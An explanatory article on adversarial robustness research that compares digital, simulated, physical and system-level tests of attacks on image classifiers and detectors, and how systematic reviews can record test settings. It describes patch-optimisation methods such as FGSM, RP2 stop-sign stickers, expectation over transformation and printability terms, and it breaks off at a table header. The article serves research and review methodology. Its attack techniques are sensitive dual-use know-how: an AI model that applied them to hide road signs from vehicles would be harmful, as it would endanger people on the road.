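# Systematic reviews of adversarial robustness research and the gap between digital and real-world tests

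## Adversarial attacks, test settings and how a systematic review works

Adversarial robustness research is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone alters their input to make them fail. Much of it concerns image recognition, and researchers usually test attacks digitally, by changing an image file, passing it to a model and recording the output. Less often, they print the altered image and photograph it, fix it to a road sign, or drive a commercial car past it. The same attack can succeed in one of these tests and fail in another. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by fixed rules and draws a joint conclusion from them, so reviewers have to record how each study tested its attack before judging how dangerous such attacks are.

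### Adversarial examples, patches and success rates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a picture of a washing machine. An image classifier, a model that assigns a label to a whole picture, labels the original "washer". After a slight change to the pixels, the classifier outputs a different label, although a person still sees a washing machine, perhaps with a little noise over it.

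Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect. The attacker has to calculate the change, and the simplest way of doing so is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its true label and θ the model's parameters. J is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether a small increase or decrease in each pixel value would raise the loss. The method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small step ε. Each step has little effect, but all of them push the output the same way. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the total shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel value still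 changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a step of 0.25, the classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

An adversarial patch is a pattern, often printable, that covers a limited area and makes a model fail when it appears in the scene. The attacker changes only that area of the image, by as much as necessary. This makes the pattern visible to people, but it also lets a camera capture it.

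The formula above requires the model's parameters. An attack made with full knowledge of the target model is called a white-box attack. Attackers of commercial products seldom have that knowledge, but they can try a transfer attack, which is built on a model they can inspect, called the surrogate, and then used on the target. Transfer is possible because separately trained models often fail on the same inputs. Kurakin and colleagues computed their images against the Inception v3 classifier, then showed the printouts to a phone app that ran a different model, which also mislabelled them.

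Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. Studies differ on what counts as a trial. In *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), a study of attacks on stop signs, every frame of a video is a trial. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, counted an image only if the classifier correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same distance and angle, so that the model's ordinary mistakes would not count as successful attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, treated a whole drive past a sign as one trial.

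Attacks also differ in their intended effect. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the wrong label the attacker chose, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In one test by Eykholt and colleagues, the same sticker and classifier gave a targeted success rate of 70% and an untargeted rate of 90%.

### Five test settings

*Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks on computer vision into digital ones, which change pixels after the camera has formed the image, and physical ones, which change the object or interfere with the camera beforehand. This division describes what the attacker does. To judge the evidence, readers also need to know how the experimenter tested the attack, and two categories are too few to describe that.

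| Setting | What reaches the model | What the experimenter scores |
|---|---|---|
| Digital evaluation | Altered data, with no sensor in between | The model's output |
| Simulated evaluation | Data from a renderer or simulator that stands in for the scene and the sensor | Usually the model's output |
| Physical evaluation | A real sensor's recording of a real object or signal | Usually the model's output |
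| System-level evaluation | Any of the above | What the whole system does, such as whether a car stops |
| Deployed-system test | Whatever a product in actual use takes in | What the product does or displays |

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign sticker with an algorithm called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It starts with stored photographs of a stop sign from many distances and angles. It then adds a candidate pattern, using a mask to keep it on the face of the sign, and adjusts the pattern until the classifier tends to output "Speed Limit 45" across the whole collection. A penalty term discourages colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Measuring the success rate on these image files would be a digital evaluation. Such a test needs few resources, is exactly repeatable, and shows that there is a pattern the model gets wrong.

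A simulated evaluation can also include the approach to the sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made new RP2 stickers, this time to hide the sign from YOLO v2, an object detector that must find the sign in a full camera image as well as name it. In a purely simulated test, one sticker worked in 100% of cases beyond 20 metres but in only 6.7% at four to five metres, a difference that the single average of 70.5% does not show.

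In a physical evaluation, an adversarial sticker has to work after it has been printed and photographed in daylight. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The classifier output "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then fixed a phone to a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour and checked every tenth frame of the video. The classifier gave the intended wrong label for 84.8% of those frames. They cropped each image to the sign by hand before classification, so the experiment did not test whether a system could find the sign.

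How such errors affect a car's driving depends on the whole system. In the 2023 study, Wang and colleagues printed an RP2 sign, filmed it from the road at distances from 45 down to 4 metres, and found that YOLO v2 missed it 71.2% of the time on average. They then simulated a car with those detection rates and software for tracking objects, planning and braking. In ten runs at 25 miles per hour, the car never crossed the stop line, because the detector still detected the sign often enough at close range for the software to keep tracking it.

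The 71.2% is also less impressive than it looks, because it is the mean of nine distance bands, and in the five farthest the detector missed the clean sign as well. The mean over the four nearer bands is about 35%. The attack could still be dangerous. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the sticker for the distances at which a car must decide to brake, the simulated car ran the stop line in all ten runs.

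A test on a deployed system involves the manufacturer's own model and design choices, which the experimenter cannot inspect. In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models, two of which recognise stop signs, and made RP2 stickers against two public surrogate models. On one car, the sticker made with Faster R-CNN hid the sign in all three drives, but the one made with YOLO v5 failed in all three. Both stickers failed every time on the second car. The reported transfer rate of RP2 between academic models was 18.9%, so three successes out of three were more than earlier work would have suggested. Three drives per combination, at five miles per hour on a rooftop car park, are too few for a precise rate, but they show that the outcome depends on the car and the surrogate.

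These figures do not measure a decline from one setting to the next, because the stickers were different, the target changed from a classifier to detectors, and the aim changed from relabelling the sign to hiding it.

"Physical" describes what reached the model, while "system-level" describes what the experimenter scored. Eykholt and colleagues ran a physical test but scored only the classifier's label, and no vehicle acted on it. The 2023 study scored the behaviour of a whole vehicle, but the vehicle was simulated. Even the test on commercial cars did not measure braking; an attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. A report of "physical attack, 100% success" therefore does not by itself show whether a car would stop.

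### From pixel changes to printed objects

The early work was entirely digital. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast method for generating them. Both papers assumed an attacker who can feed data directly to the model. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples still work when seen through a camera. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, cropped the pictures out automatically and passed them to Inception v3.

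The answer depended on the attack. With the fast method and a step of 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, the classifier got about 64% of the altered pictures wrong, both as files and as photographs. With a more refined method, which takes many small steps towards the label with the lowest predicted probability, it got 99% of the files wrong but only 40% of the photographs, a lower share than with the fast method. It also got 29% of the clean photographs in that batch wrong. The conditions were mild because the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, a limit that the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also points out.

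Also in 2016, Sharif and colleagues fooled face recognition with patterns printed on eyeglass frames. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) recounts a dispute that followed. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that attacks would fail under realistic changes of view. Athalye and colleagues responded with 3D-printed objects, and Eykholt and colleagues with a stop sign bearing stickers. Lu and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that the stickers had fooled classifiers given neatly cropped signs, whereas a car needs a detector.

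The sticker group then tested detectors. *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) reported that YOLO v2 detected the altered sign only from close by, probably too late to brake, and that the same stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in many frames. A fuller study, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), reported that the stop sign went undetected in at least 85% of indoor video frames. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, the sign reader of a production car. Both sides in the 2017 dispute had sound experiments, but they disagreed because they had tested different targets. A review that groups both under "physical attacks on stop signs" would wrongly record a contradiction.

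### The steps of a systematic review

Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, define a systematic review as one that uses explicit, systematic methods to bring together the findings of studies on a clearly formulated question. Reviewers set down their rules in a protocol before they begin, so that the results they come across do not influence which studies they keep. The work then goes through six steps:

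- **Question.** The reviewers state what they want to know, for example how often a printed patch makes a car miss a stop sign. "How vulnerable is traffic-sign recognition?" is a much wider question and lets in all five test settings.
- **Search.** They run written search strings in named databases and note the dates. Each title or abstract they find is a record.
- **Screening.** They compare the records, and then the full texts, with their inclusion and exclusion criteria. Two people often do this independently. One study may have several reports, such as a preprint and a conference paper, and should count once.
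- **Extraction.** They copy the same items from every study into a form: the attack, the target, the number of trials, the definition of success, the result.
- **Appraisal.** They judge how far each study's design could have distorted its result, for instance whether the experimenters also filmed a clean sign. They also consider indirectness, the distance between the conditions a study tested and those the review wants to draw conclusions about.
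- **Synthesis.** They combine the results. If the studies supply comparable estimates with their variances, a meta-analysis can produce a pooled figure. Otherwise the reviewers tabulate and compare.

### What PRISMA 2020 asks for

PRISMA stands for Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses. The 2020 version has a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram that shows how many records reviewers found, screened and kept. Among other things, reviewers should give the full search strategy for every database, say how many people screened each record, and define every outcome and other variable they collected. They should explain how they grouped studies for synthesis and how certain they are of the combined evidence. They should also cite studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, explain why, and disclose any departure from the protocol. Page and colleagues wrote the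 checklist primarily for reviews of health interventions, but many of its items suit other subjects.

PRISMA is a guideline for reporting systematic reviews. Page and colleagues state that it is not meant to guide how reviewers conduct a review and that nobody should use it to grade a review's quality, for which other tools exist. Roever, Page and Moher (2026), two of whom are members of the PRISMA team, write in *PRISMA 2020* that transparent reporting does not by itself ensure rigour or valid findings.

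Following the checklist also does not make the underlying studies representative. A review could report all 27 items in full and still include only digital evaluations, if its search and criteria selected only those. The checklist requires reviewers to define the variables they extract but lets them choose which ones, and it does not list test setting. Reviewers must also discuss the limitations of the evidence, but they will have a hard time noticing that camera, simulator or vehicle tests are missing if they never recorded which of these each study used.

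## How few studies test attacks physically, and why

There appears to be no count of physical tests for the whole field. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports more than 8,000 preprints on adversarial machine learning from 2018 to 2023, while researchers' hand counts each cover fewer than 100 papers. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, state that most research concerns digital attacks, but they give no figure. Their survey of 94 attacks could not supply one because they set out to collect physical attacks. The available figures come from reviews with narrower questions.

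### Counts from driving research

The most detailed count, in *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), concerns autonomous driving. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for literature reviews in computer security. The researchers searched papers from leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics published from 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known works from elsewhere. They kept 53 papers and listed each attack or defence under the component it concerned, such as camera-based object detection or the software that works out the car's position. Papers that dealt with several components received several entries, for a total of 63.

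For each entry, they recorded whether the evaluation was system-level, with the rest of the driving software running, or component-level, covering only the output of the component under attack. Of the 63 entries, 57 (90.5%) had a component-level evaluation and 16 (25.4%) had a system-level one. Ten had both, so 47 entries, nearly three quarters, had only a component-level evaluation. For camera object detection, the most studied component, the system-level share was 7.4%, which is consistent with two of 27 entries.

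These percentages do not show how many studies ran physical tests. Among system-level studies, Shen and colleagues name three papers that used a real vehicle and eight that used simulation. The 25.4% would also exclude some physical tests, such as the drive-by test by Eykholt and colleagues, who scored only the classifier's label.

Shen and colleagues also left out papers that altered pixels without explaining how an attacker could do the same on the road. The 25.4% therefore covers only papers that took some account of real conditions. The share among all papers on attacks against driving models would probably be lower.

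A later review, *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024), offers a rough check. It covers only attacks that make a car or drone fail as a whole. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues read 50 papers in full and kept 21. Some of the excluded papers had tested an attack on a dataset without running a driving system, or on footage the researchers had filmed from a car with a human driver. Others had attacked an actual vehicle but reported only the model's errors. A third group had interfered with a sensor without targeting a deep-learning model, a reason unrelated to the level of evaluation. Because the review does not break down the 29 exclusions by reason, 21 out of 50 is not the share of papers that tested attacks at the system level. The 50 papers had also already been selected because their titles and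 abstracts looked promising.

### Counts from machine learning more broadly

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used image data. The researchers experimented on benchmarks (standard public test material) in 80% of the papers and on real machine-learning systems in 20%. A real system here can be driving software or an online translation service, so the 20% includes tests on working products that involved no sensor or physical object.

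The only large collection that separates digital from physical attacks belongs to a risk-assessment tool. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, built the tool to rank the attacks that threaten a given machine-learning system. Its risk formula needs success rates from earlier research, and they collected these in three steps:

- They searched academic databases with terms for types of attack and fields of application, and kept papers from 2010 onwards that had appeared in a chosen list of high-impact journals and conferences.
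- They turned each paper's text, tables and figures into a form that software could read.
- They had the language model GPT-4o extract the attacks as separate records. Each record gives the target model, the data, the attacker's knowledge, whether the attack was digital or physical, and the success rate in each mode. A second prompt cleaned up unclear entries.

One paper can yield several records. If researchers tried white-box and black-box versions of an attack (the black-box version uses no knowledge of the model's inner workings), each in two fields, their paper has four records in the dataset.

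Computer vision accounted for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%. Shapira and colleagues found that 14.5% of speech attacks, such as sounds that make a voice assistant mishear a command, were physical. They found no physical attacks in natural language processing, which deals with text. For computer vision, where physical attacks include printed patches and altered stop signs, they chart the split between physical and digital attacks but do not state the percentage in their discussion. They describe physical attacks as particularly notable in speech, which suggests that the share in computer vision is lower.

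The 14.5% figure is uncertain because the dataset is not fully accurate. Shapira and colleagues checked 50 random records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8, but that score covers whole records, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o confused digital with physical. When one category is rare, even a small error rate in the common one can noticeably inflate the rare one's share. Suppose that 10% of the speech records were truly physical and the model recognised all of them, but also labelled 5% of the digital ones as physical. The dataset would then show a physical share of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%, nearly one and a half times the true share.

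Another figure often cited in this context comes from *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed a different kind of research. It checked 30 papers from the same four security conferences for ten common mistakes. These papers use machine learning for security tasks such as finding malware or detecting network intrusions, rather than studying attacks on machine learning. Even the four on website fingerprinting, which is itself an attack, use machine learning as the attacker's tool for working out which sites a person visits.

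One of the ten mistakes is "lab-only evaluation", which Arp and colleagues define as testing a system solely in the laboratory without discussing the practical limitations. It was at least partly present in more than half of the papers. A team that tested only in the laboratory but narrowed its claims accordingly might not be counted, so the share of papers with no test outside the laboratory may be higher.

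The figure rests on a careful procedure. Two reviewers from a pool of six assessed each paper independently, then discussed it in front of a third, who could settle disputes. Where doubt remained, they chose the milder rating. They changed their criteria twice, and each time the original reviewers went back over the papers they had finished. Before any disputes were settled, agreement between reviewers was 0.832 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually consider values above 0.8 reliable.

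### Why the percentages cannot be compared

| Source | Unit and number | Work covered | Property counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 63 entries from 53 papers | Security of AI in autonomous driving, 2017–2021 | System-level evaluation, real or simulated | 25.4%; camera object detection 7.4% |
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88 papers | Attacks and defences at four security conferences, 2019–2021 | Experiments on real machine-learning systems | 20% |
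| Shapira and colleagues | Attack records, often several per paper | Attacks in selected venues since 2010 | Physical attack | Speech 14.5%; text none |
| Arp and colleagues | 30 papers | Machine learning used for security tasks | Laboratory tests only, with limits not fully discussed | More than half |

The percentage of physical tests can depend heavily on whether reviewers count papers or attack records. If researchers test ten versions of an attack on image files, then print and photograph only the best one, the physical share for their paper is 100% when reviewers count papers and 10% when they count attack records. Researchers usually print only their best candidates, so counting records will tend to give a lower physical share than counting papers, even for the same literature.

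A collection's physical share also depends on the subjects it covers. An attack on a text classifier has no obvious physical form, so a collection that includes text will have a lower physical share than one restricted to cars. In the speech literature that Shen and colleagues consulted, 94% of the attacks on speech systems had a system-level evaluation. This is evidence against concluding that driving researchers test more realistically, even though the physical share is 25.4% for driving and 14.5% for speech.

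Both speech figures can be correct because a system-level test does not have to be physical. For example, a researcher can test a complete speech recogniser by feeding it an altered audio file and checking the transcript, without using a loudspeaker or a microphone.

Averaging these percentages would therefore be meaningless. Still, in each body of attack research for which a percentage exists, tests on real objects, whole vehicles or working products are the minority, except for speech and drones at system level. How small that minority is across the whole field is unknown.

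### The lack of a recent count

The FRAME dataset, from August 2025, is the newest source of figures on physical testing. No review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the count by Shen and colleagues, which covers papers up to 2021. About 85% of those papers appeared after 2019, when the subject was growing quickly, so the literature has probably changed a lot since then. It is not known whether the share of system-level tests has gone up or down.

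Recent reviews do not record how many studies tested attacks physically. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a separate review from the one by Shen and colleagues, examined 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. It traces how a false sensor reading could pass through the vehicle's software and end in a crash. Its overview of the attacks lists the platform, the sensor, the surroundings, the attacker's knowledge and this chain of errors, but not how the original researchers tested the attack. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overview which of the plausible crashes anyone has produced.

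*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies of attacks that change one or very few pixels. Its authors scored each study for reproducibility, variety of datasets and methodological rigour. They say that narrow evaluation settings may limit how far the findings generalise, but they did not score the test setting.

### Cost and time

The best evidence on why so few researchers test attacks physically would come from asking them. The closest available is a survey by Arp and colleagues, who wrote to 135 researchers whose papers they had assessed. Of the 49 who replied, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent in security papers, and the respondents did not count it among the mistakes that are easy to avoid. Arp and colleagues did not ask what prevented testing outside the lab, and the replies covered only 13 of the 30 papers.

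Researchers most often give cost as the reason for not testing attacks physically. Shen and colleagues quote $250,000 for one autonomous vehicle, which most university groups cannot afford. A group also needs a test track, time to set up the experiment, and precautions against the accident that the attack is meant to cause. Shen and colleagues rate simulation above real vehicles on cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility, and below them only on fidelity. But researchers have to adapt the simulator before they can add an altered sign to the scene or feed false signals to a sensor.

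A comparison with neighbouring fields fits this explanation. According to the reviews that Shen and colleagues drew on, every attack study on drones included a system-level evaluation, as did 94% of those on speech recognition. Drones and microphones cost far less than self-driving cars. But an attack's effect is also easier to measure on a speech system. A researcher can see at once whether the system has misheard a command, whereas a missed stop sign leads to an accident only if the tracking and braking software also fails. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of equipment prices from that of measurement difficulty.

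Physical trials without vehicles still take work. For the 2025 study *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, researchers printed a computed pattern on cloth and had it made into shirts and trousers. They recruited two people to wear the clothes, filmed them turning in circles and took frames from the video at even intervals. To test another pattern, they would have needed another set of clothes. A group that wanted to compare five patterns on two people at 15 combinations of distance and angle would have to film 150 arrangements, before adding ordinary clothes as a control or repeating anything in different light. With stored images, a program can run the same comparison automatically.

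Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, say this overhead is why earlier studies of patches measured success mainly on digital images, and why real-world tests were usually limited and qualitative. They do not count such studies or measure the time involved. In their own experiment, they reduced the work by displaying the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of people, which let them change the patch without reprinting it and keep the pose constant. However, such a test does not cover printing. Because the patches were shown on a screen, they could drop the usual penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

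Cost explains the shortage of vehicle tests better than the shortage of camera tests. Kurakin and colleagues needed only an office printer and a phone for their camera test, while Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented cars for their 2024 study. The prices and working steps are well documented, but that they influence researchers' decisions is an inference. Shen and colleagues say only that component-level evaluation is "likely" so common because it is easier.

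### Benchmarks and the habit of comparison

Public datasets and leaderboards make digital results easy to compare. RobustBench, a leaderboard for defended image classifiers, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of digital attacks. Anyone can run the same attacks on the same images and see a difference of one percentage point between two models. Two groups that photograph different printed patches with different cameras in different weather cannot compare their results this way. Shen and colleagues argue that driving results, too, are comparable only if everyone uses the same scenario and the same measure, because braking distance depends on speed and road. They began to build a shared test platform called PASS.

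Researchers also base their experiments on earlier ones. In 2025 Bagley and colleagues computed their patches against YOLO v2, a detector that researchers were already attacking with stickers in 2017, so that their results would be comparable with earlier work. The experimenters who made the adversarial clothes likewise used the same measures as previous studies. Each decision is reasonable, but the first group to try a new kind of test has no earlier results to compare with its own, which makes the test less attractive.

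Complaints about this pattern date back to at least 2018, when Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract "toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. In the later count by Apruzzese and colleagues, 80% of papers used benchmarks, so standard test material still dominated. This is good evidence of the habit, but it does not establish that leaderboards cause it, since researchers short of money and time would choose public datasets even without published rankings.

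Researchers may also skip physical tests to avoid reporting less impressive results. In every field that FRAME's dataset covers, the recorded success rates are higher for digital attacks than for physical ones. This explanation is a guess, as nobody seems to have studied whether the lower rates put researchers off.

### Hardware that others cannot copy

There is firmer evidence that physical experiments are hard to share. Shen and colleagues looked for the code behind every paper in their review. They found it for seven of the 34 papers from security conferences, and for only one of the 12 that attacked sensors, for instance by shining a laser into a camera. More than half of the papers from computer vision and machine learning conferences came with code.

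Shen and colleagues found that half of the papers on speech recognition at the same kind of conference came with code, which suggests that the gap isn't simply due to security researchers being less willing to publish theirs. Most attacks on speech use sound, which researchers can store in a file and test digitally, while a laser attack depends on a device that somebody has to build. Hardware is therefore the most likely explanation for the gap, although with 12 papers, a few decisions either way would change the percentage noticeably.

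Detailed documentation can solve much of the problem. One group that attacked lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, published its circuit diagrams, parts lists and procedures, which let others rebuild the equipment and develop the attack further. More often, researchers imitate the hardware in software. They measure what their device does to a sensor in a small physical experiment, such as how a beam of light creates a flare in the lens, and then add the same effect to thousands of stored images. The resulting success rate comes mostly from digital tests, even though the attack and the first measurements are physical.

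Commercial products are also hard to test because access is limited. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that outsiders often cannot observe the models inside working products, and sometimes cannot reach them at all. In some systems, users never learn whether an input triggered a decision, or learn it only after an unpredictable delay, so an experimenter may be unable to tell whether an attack worked.

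### Ethics and safety

Arp and colleagues recommend testing systems in practice, but add that ethical and privacy constraints sometimes rule this out. A hidden stop sign on a public road endangers people who never agreed to take part, and a camera pointed at a street films passers-by. Experiments on person detectors or face recognition need human subjects, for which universities commonly require an ethics review.

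It is unknown how many experiments this has prevented or delayed. None of the reviews with counts recorded ethics approval, and none of the reviewers asked researchers about it. The available examples mostly show researchers adapting their experiments rather than being prevented from running them. The clothing study used two recruited adults, and Wang and colleagues drove at five miles per hour on a rooftop car park. Bagley and colleagues used cut-outs instead of live subjects, though their stated reason was consistency. Such arrangements make a trial possible, but with fewer people and milder conditions.

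### Attacks that fail

Attacks are more likely to fail in physical tests than in digital ones, and a failed attack may be hard to publish. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that unsuccessful attacks deserve attention, because weak attackers are more common in practice than all-knowing ones. They cite FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from network traffic, as a good example. Its developers first tested it against attackers who didn't know it existed, and reported that those attackers failed. But this result appeared in a paper about a new system that worked, which is easier to publish than a paper about a failed attack.

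Researchers sometimes publish negative results in a separate paper, as Lu and colleagues did in 2017 with stop signs, but one prominent case does not show how many others went unpublished. In medicine, researchers register many trials before they begin, so reviewers can look for those that were never published. Adversarial robustness research has no comparable custom, and none of the reviews that give counts estimated how many results are missing.

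The low percentages of studies reporting physical tests could mean that researchers seldom run them, which would leave reviewers with little evidence. Alternatively, researchers may run more physical tests than they report and publish mainly the successes. The published physical success rates would then be too high, and collecting more published papers would not correct them.

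## What changes between the image file and the camera

In a physical test, an adversarial pattern passes through a printer, the air, a lens, a sensor and several stages of software before it reaches the model. Each of these alters the pattern's colours or shape, and attackers usually control only the printing and mounting. Physical tests should therefore produce lower success rates than digital ones, even if researchers published every result. The measured drop varies widely between experiments.

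### The imaging chain

A printer can reproduce only some of the colours that an image file can contain. It replaces the others with the closest colours it can mix, and ink and paper also alter many of the colours it can reproduce. *TRAP* (2026), which describes a patch attack on models that control robots, reports that a patch optimised only on image files generally stops working once printed. To correct for this, the attacker prints a board of reference colours, photographs it, and trains a small neural network to predict how each colour in the file will appear in a photograph. The attacker then optimises the patch using the predicted colours. The predictions hold for the printer, camera and lighting used in this step, but may be wrong for others.

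The attacker then has to mount the pattern. A sheet of paper stays flat on a road sign, but a pattern on a shirt creases and stretches, and one on a car roof curves. A pattern that must sit in an exact position beside an object can also fail if the attacker places it a few centimetres away from that position.

The farther the camera is from the pattern, the fewer pixels the pattern fills in the photograph. If a pattern is 200 pixels wide in the file but only 20 pixels wide in the photograph, each pixel in the photograph averages the light from a ten-by-ten block of the pattern's pixels. Bagley and colleagues describe this as colour mixing, which smooths out fine detail and weakens the attack. Viewing the pattern from the side squeezes it further in one direction.

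Lighting affects the brightness and colour of everything in view, and a shadow sometimes covers only part of the pattern. A glossy surface may reflect the sun, leaving a white area with no pattern.

The lens blurs the image slightly, and the sensor adds random noise. Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each point, so the camera's software fills in the missing values from neighbouring points. It then usually reduces noise, sharpens edges, corrects the colours and compresses the file. Manufacturers process images differently, and Bagley and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of camera significantly affected an attack.

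Finally, many models need images of a fixed size, so software shrinks the photograph and averages neighbouring pixels again. A digital test can reproduce this step exactly if the researchers insert the pattern before resizing.

### Why a faint change disappears and a patch may not

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by ε, often in opposite directions for neighbouring pixels. If a camera or a resizing program averages four pixels, two raised by ε and two lowered by ε, the changes cancel out: (ε + ε − ε − ε) / 4 = 0. Noise and colour errors of a few levels on the 0 to 255 scale can also mask a change of similar size.

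Some faint changes survive the camera under easy conditions, as those made with the fast method did in a test by Kurakin and colleagues. Changes made with the refined method lost more of their effect, probably because that method's many small steps fit them more closely to the exact pixel values.

A patch can instead contain large areas of strong colour. A red block and a green block that are each 20 pixels wide are still red and green after a tenfold reduction to two pixels each. But without further constraints, optimisation often produces fine speckle, which works on an image file but not from a distance.

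### How attack designers allow for the camera

The main technique is expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D-printed objects. The attacker looks for the patch P* with the lowest average loss over many scenes and viewing conditions:

P\* = argmin_P 𝔼ₓ,ₜ [ L( f( A(x, P, t) ) ) ]

Here x is an image of a scene and t is a viewing condition, such as a rotation, size and brightness. A inserts the patch into the scene under that condition, and f is the model. The loss L is low when the attack works, such as when a detector gives a car a low score. Nobody can average over every condition, so a program draws a random sample, adjusts the patch to lower the average loss on that sample, and repeats this many thousands of times. The resulting patch may be weaker under any single condition than one made for that condition alone, but it works over a wider range of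 conditions.

Two further terms deal with printing and fine detail. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used both to hide cars from a detector for overhead images. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, later used the same loss for each training image i:

Lᵢ(P) = max(Sᵢ) + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

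Sᵢ is the set of objectness scores in that image, which express the detector's confidence that a region contains an object. The weights δ and γ were 0.01 and 2.5. NPS is the non-printability score:

NPS(P) = Σᵤ,ᵥ min_{c ∈ C} ‖pᵤ,ᵥ − c‖

For each pixel p at position (u, v), it takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a list C of printable colours, and adds up these distances. A patch made only of colours on the list scores zero. TV is the total variation, shown here for one colour channel:

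TV(P) = Σᵤ,ᵥ √[ (pᵤ,ᵥ − pᵤ₊₁,ᵥ)² + (pᵤ,ᵥ − pᵤ,ᵥ₊₁)² ]

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so speckle scores high and a single flat colour scores zero. Sharif and colleagues introduced this term for their adversarial eyeglass frames. Bagley and colleagues go further by repeatedly grouping the pixels into blocks of one colour during optimisation, so that the patch keeps its structure when it shrinks.

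Woo and Lee tested different values of the smoothing parameter γ. Their patch lowered objectness scores by an average of 33.18% with γ at 0, 80.79% at 1.0, and 47.19% at 40, where the patch was almost a single colour. They interpret this as a balance between printability and strength, but the tests were digital, so printing cannot explain why a smoother patch did better. A likelier reason is that their software shrank each image before detection, which blurs speckle even without a camera.

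Experimenters who show patches on a screen, as Bagley and colleagues did, can drop some of these terms. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) reports an attack on a commercial face-recognition camera using a patch on a smartphone screen, and leaves out total variation because the patch didn't have to be printed.

### Why sampled viewing conditions are still a digital test

Every transformation in the formula is a calculation on an image file. The designer chooses which conditions to include and how far each can vary. Du and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees either way, contrast between 80% and 120% of normal, small changes in brightness and some random noise. A high average success rate provides no evidence about conditions the designer left out, which could include glare, dust or a camera's sharpening.

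Digital tests also usually use the same list of transformations that was used to optimise the patch. Du and colleagues, for example, inserted the finished patch into new photographs of the same places and applied the same random transformations as during optimisation. Good results therefore showed that the patch worked on unfamiliar photographs, but not that the transformations resembled real conditions.

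Simulating more conditions doesn't reliably solve the problem. Woo and Lee optimised some patches with simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light, and concluded that this did not help. These patches were weaker than the others when measured by objectness, even on test images with simulated weather. But they were stronger in all six comparisons by mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detector accuracy that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. These results don't show whether weather simulation helps outdoors, because Du and colleagues printed only patches made without it for their physical trials.

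### Patches on the roof and around the car

Attacks can also rank differently in digital and physical tests. Woo and Lee compared a patch on a car's roof with three strips laid on the ground around the car. The strips reduced objectness more on image files, but the roof patch did better in physical tests.

| Patch | Digital objectness reduction | Digital mAP (56.22% without a patch) | Physical reduction, grey car | Physical reduction, white car |
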